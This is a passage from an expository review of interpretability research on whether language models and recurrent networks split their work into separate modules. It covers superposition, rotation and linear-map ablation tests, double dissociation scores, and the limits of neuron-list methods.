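Learning a rule twice takes more parameters than learning it once, so Klerings and colleagues describe sharing between similar tasks as more efficient. But keeping tasks separate may use only a small share of a model's neurons. If each of the 17 text subtasks in their analysis had 100 neurons to itself, the total would be 1,700, or under 5 per cent of the neurons in a 12-layer decoder. The real number could be several times higher, since a task may depend on many neurons outside its top 100.

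Needing more training data is probably a more serious problem for a child-scale model. A shared module learns from every example of a rule, whereas two copies each learn from only some of them. If a corpus contained 10,000 useful examples, divided evenly between two kinds of sentence, each copy would have 5,000. Sharing can also help with unfamiliar cases. Suppose a network is trained to calculate *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e*, where every letter is a single digit. A shared multiplier practises with numbers up to 18 in the second expression, which can help it calculate the first when *a* is later greater than 9.

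The argument for separation is that it protects what a network has already learned. Training on a new task can overwrite the weights an earlier task depends on (catastrophic interference). If the tasks use different weights, training on one doesn't disrupt the other. Separation helps most when tasks conflict, as addition and multiplication do when they require different answers from the same numbers. Two copies of addition don't conflict, so separating them helps little. By this reasoning, separate neurons for grammar and world knowledge could help a model, while separate neurons for two kinds of grammatical agreement would mostly waste training examples.

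Size also affects whether a network shares weights between tasks. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. After each task, they froze the weights it used. Later tasks could have reused many of those weights, but the network shared few of them until it ran out of free ones. A small network might therefore share more than a large one. But language models learn all their tasks together with no frozen weights, so they may run short of capacity at a different point or not at all.

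### Neurons that take part in several features

Using lists of top neurons also means assuming that a neuron is a sensible unit to assign to a task. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming symbols and personal names. Neuroscientists call the same property mixed selectivity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes.

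A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Here is how three features could fit into two neurons:

| Feature | Effect on neuron 1 | Effect on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the table and adding the results. When only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and −0.5 for A. A threshold at zero removes the false reading for A. When both are present, each reading is 0.5 instead of 1, and the threshold doesn't correct this error. But if each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, they occur together in only about 1 in 10,000 inputs. Superposition therefore works best for rare features, and common ones may need their own directions.

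In this example, setting neuron 1 to zero removes A and lowers B and C to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves A intact and lowers B and C to 0.25. Neither neuron belongs to B or C alone, so ablating single neurons could not separate B from C.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that small artificial networks can represent features in superposition, and notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers are often extremely polysemantic, as the theory predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons exist, but superposition may be only one of their causes.

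Polysemantic neurons can make a network look less modular than it is, because unrelated tasks that use the same neurons for different features will have overlapping top-100 lists. The network can also look more modular than it is if two tasks share a feature spread thinly across many neurons, since their lists may then overlap very little.

### Finding separate functions by rotation

Saha and colleagues look for modules among directions as well as neurons. Their framework has three levels:

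- At the unit level, each function must have its own neurons. The researchers may sort the neurons into groups but not mix their activations.
- At the orthogonal level, they may rotate the activations before dividing them up. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- At the linear level, they may also stretch and skew the activations, provided that they can reverse the change.

Two neurons are enough to show what a rotation can do. Let *a* be 1 when a subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and let *b* be 1 when an object floats and −1 when it sinks. Suppose the activations are

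*n*₁ = 0.71*a* + 0.71*b*

*n*₂ = 0.71*a* − 0.71*b*

Later layers can recover both answers, since (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2 gives *a* and (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/√2 gives *b*. If neuron 1 is set to zero, the recovered value of *a* becomes (*a* − *b*)/2. This has the right sign when *a* and *b* differ, but it is zero when they are equal, leaving the network at chance on *a*.

| What the researcher removes | Accuracy on agreement | Accuracy on floating |
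|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The direction *n*₁ + *n*₂ | 50% | 100% |
| The direction *n*₁ − *n*₂ | 100% | 50% |

Removing either neuron harms both tasks equally, so testing single neurons would show no modularity. But rotating the activations by 45 degrees reveals two directions that separate the tasks perfectly.

Saha and colleagues summarise such a table with the double dissociation index:

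DDI = max(smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop, 0)

An intended drop is the loss of accuracy on the task whose neurons or directions the researcher removed, and an unintended drop is the loss on the other task. In the example, the index is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the neurons and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the directions. The index can in principle approach 1, but its practical maximum depends on how accurate guessing is, so a network that falls from 100 per cent to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers scores only 0.5.

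A rotation can't always separate two quantities into different neurons. Suppose *a* affects only neuron 1, while *b* adds 0.6*b* to neuron 1 and 0.8*b* to neuron 2. Their directions are 53 degrees apart, and no rotation can change that angle. A linear map can still separate them, because *n*₁ − 0.75*n*₂ equals *a* and 1.25*n*₂ equals *b*, but it has to stretch some directions more than others. The condition number, the ratio of the greatest stretch to the least, is 2 here and rises as the angle between the two directions shrinks.

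### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues ran their causal tests on recurrent networks, which update one set of units repeatedly over time. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks from neuroscience. One task is to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks share no computation, so a modular network should compute them separately.

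The researchers compared networks whose activation function was softplus, which stays close to zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, with networks that used tanh, which levels off for large positive and large negative inputs. They removed each task's neurons or directions at every time step and measured accuracy on new trials.

| How the researchers divided the activations | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
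|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons, with a learned assignment | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network appears to have no modules at the level of neurons, yet it has a clear double dissociation after a rotation. A random response would count as correct one time in five, so a network that fell from over 95 per cent accuracy to random responses would score about 0.75 to 0.8. A score of 0.47 is therefore a substantial but incomplete separation. Some of the improvement from rotation to linear map is built into the procedure, because the researchers started each linear search from the rotation they had found and kept the best version.

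The softplus result bears on the child-scale studies' choice of MLP neurons. Many transformers use activation functions that, like softplus, are near zero for most negative inputs. Their MLP neurons may therefore be more specialised than individual entries of the residual stream, where no such function applies. This is only an analogy between very different networks, but it gives some support to scoring MLP neurons first.

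In a second experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. A linear map separated the two judgements, but neither neurons nor rotations did. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy from 87 per cent to 51 on motion, near chance, but only to 84 on colour. Removing the colour subspace had the reverse effect. These figures give an index of 0.28, about three-quarters of the highest score possible for a two-choice task when accuracy starts at 87 per cent.

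### The language-model result rests on retrieval

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate in language models under subspace ablation, but the experiment they describe doesn't involve ablation. They used the models only to turn sentences into vectors, then tested whether one part of each vector recorded sentence structure and another recorded meaning.

The researchers trained the linear map on about 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure about something else. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". For 627 new sentences, the researchers looked for the nearest match in each subspace. The score below measures the advantage of the intended subspace over the other one. A structure score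 of 0.94 means that searching the meaning subspace turned up the structural match only 6 per cent as often as searching the structure subspace did.

| Model | Score | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Structure | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160m | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410m | Structure | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410m | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
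| GPT-2 XL | Structure | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The scores are good evidence that the models' activations contain separable information about structure and meaning, but not that the models use this information separately. To test that, researchers would have to remove the structure subspace while the model runs and check whether it starts to predict "is" after "the keys" but still predicts that rubber ducks float. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests like this as a natural next step.

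It is also unclear what the structure subspace records. The whale and dolphin sentences share the words "through", "their" and "when", so recording these small words might be enough to match them. Saha and colleagues found that sentences with the same structure rarely had the same token at the same position. But when the model splits a long word into several tokens, all the later words shift position, so this count could miss many shared words.

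### Whether a learned map could find separation anywhere

If researchers can transform the activations freely, they may create the separation they are looking for. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some transformation of the activations aligns the two. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves the identity of the input and can produce any of the outputs. A sufficiently flexible transformation can then compute from the activations what the algorithm would do, and produce new activations that make the network give that answer.

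They demonstrated the problem on the Mary-and-John task, where they looked for a variable that records the order of the names. To test a candidate, they swapped its value between two prompts and counted how often the model gave the answer the algorithm predicted. With a non-linear map, the answers matched the prediction 100 per cent of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In Pythia-410m, the most complex map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000.

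Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Such a test is therefore meaningful only because it is restricted to linear maps. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts have non-linear representations. A linear search could miss a module that uses such representations.

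Even linear maps can fit chance patterns, so Saha and colleagues added several controls. In the motion and colour networks, their trained maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. They also tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest score for any such pair was 0.052, so the method can evidently return a negative result when it should.

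These controls are less helpful for the language models. The researchers ran the shuffled-label test for pretrained models on a vision model, and they report no similar test for syntax and semantics. They also list no control with an untrained network, the setting where Sutter and colleagues found the most misleading results. Some of the linear maps for the vision model had condition numbers of around 10,000. In two dimensions, that would mean separating directions about 0.01 degrees apart, so slight noise could overwhelm the difference.

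Controls of this type cannot rule out duplication. Two copies of addition would pass all of these tests, because the network can lose one copy and keep the other.

### Information that researchers can read but not remove

A network can contain information about a task without using it where researchers find it. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted motion strength well (*R*² = 0.77) and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and only the larger subspaces mattered for the networks' decisions.

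Armstrong and colleagues found a similar gap in their three language models. A linear classifier could identify a question's subject, such as biomedicine or the humanities, from the activations with over 85 per cent accuracy. But removing the top neurons for one subject also harmed performance on the others. By contrast, when the neurons removed were those for a language or computer code, the damage to the target was between 37 and more than 500 times as large as the damage elsewhere. The question format may have helped the classifier, because the elementary science questions all came from different tests than the rest.

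The lists of neurons do not show this difference. For each subject and each language, the researchers selected the 2 per cent of neurons with the largest share of their activity in that subject or language. Two random lists of that size would have a Jaccard index of 1.0 per cent.

| Lists compared | Jaccard index | Could the researchers remove one and spare the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of languages, including code | 0.3% or less | Yes, almost completely |
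| Biomedicine and elementary science | 1.2–1.6% | Only partly |
| Other pairs of subjects | 0.15% or less | Only partly |

Nearly all these lists overlap less than random ones. The selection method makes this likely, since a neuron's shares add up to 100 per cent and a large share for one subject leaves less for the others. The subject lists look as separate as the language lists, but only the language neurons have a clearly separate function. Klerings and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, but no one has tested their grammar and world-knowledge lists by ablation.

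The result for subjects leaves open whether another method could separate them. Armstrong and colleagues removed neurons rather than directions, and they acknowledge that choosing neurons by activity may miss some that matter. A linear classifier can identify the subject from the activations, so some direction in them must encode it. Removing a subspace around that direction, as Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks, would be a fairer test.

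### Modules found without choosing tasks

All these studies begin with a researcher's list of tasks, which may not match the way a network divides its work. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by sorting neurons and prompts at the same time. They ran 7,000 varied prompts through models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded how active each neuron was on each prompt. Their algorithm puts every neuron and every prompt into one of *K* groups, then moves them between groups one by one to increase

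score = average activity within groups × balance of group sizes

The second factor prevents a solution with one huge group and several tiny ones. The algorithm stops when no move improves the score.

The method assigns each neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap. Yu and colleagues present this as a simplification that captures a neuron's main function. The lack of overlap therefore comes from the method and is not a finding about the model. A polysemantic neuron goes into a single group even if it has other functions.

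Yu and colleagues tested their groups by using only the average activity of each group to predict which of seven categories, such as mathematics, translation or writing, a new prompt belonged to. With 15 groups in the largest model, the prediction was right 82 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for guessing. Groups from *k*-means, a standard clustering method, reached 79 per cent. Many different groupings of the neurons seem to carry information about the category, so the accuracy is weak evidence for any one of them. Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so it is unknown whether removing the mathematics group would harm mathematics without harming translation.

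Format is also a problem for their method. To name the groups, they gave another language model the prompts that activated each group most strongly and asked what the prompts had in common. In an example with five groups, creative writing and competitive programming could be considered skills. The other three were instructions to play a role or follow a detailed specification, short direct questions, and prompts in languages other than English.
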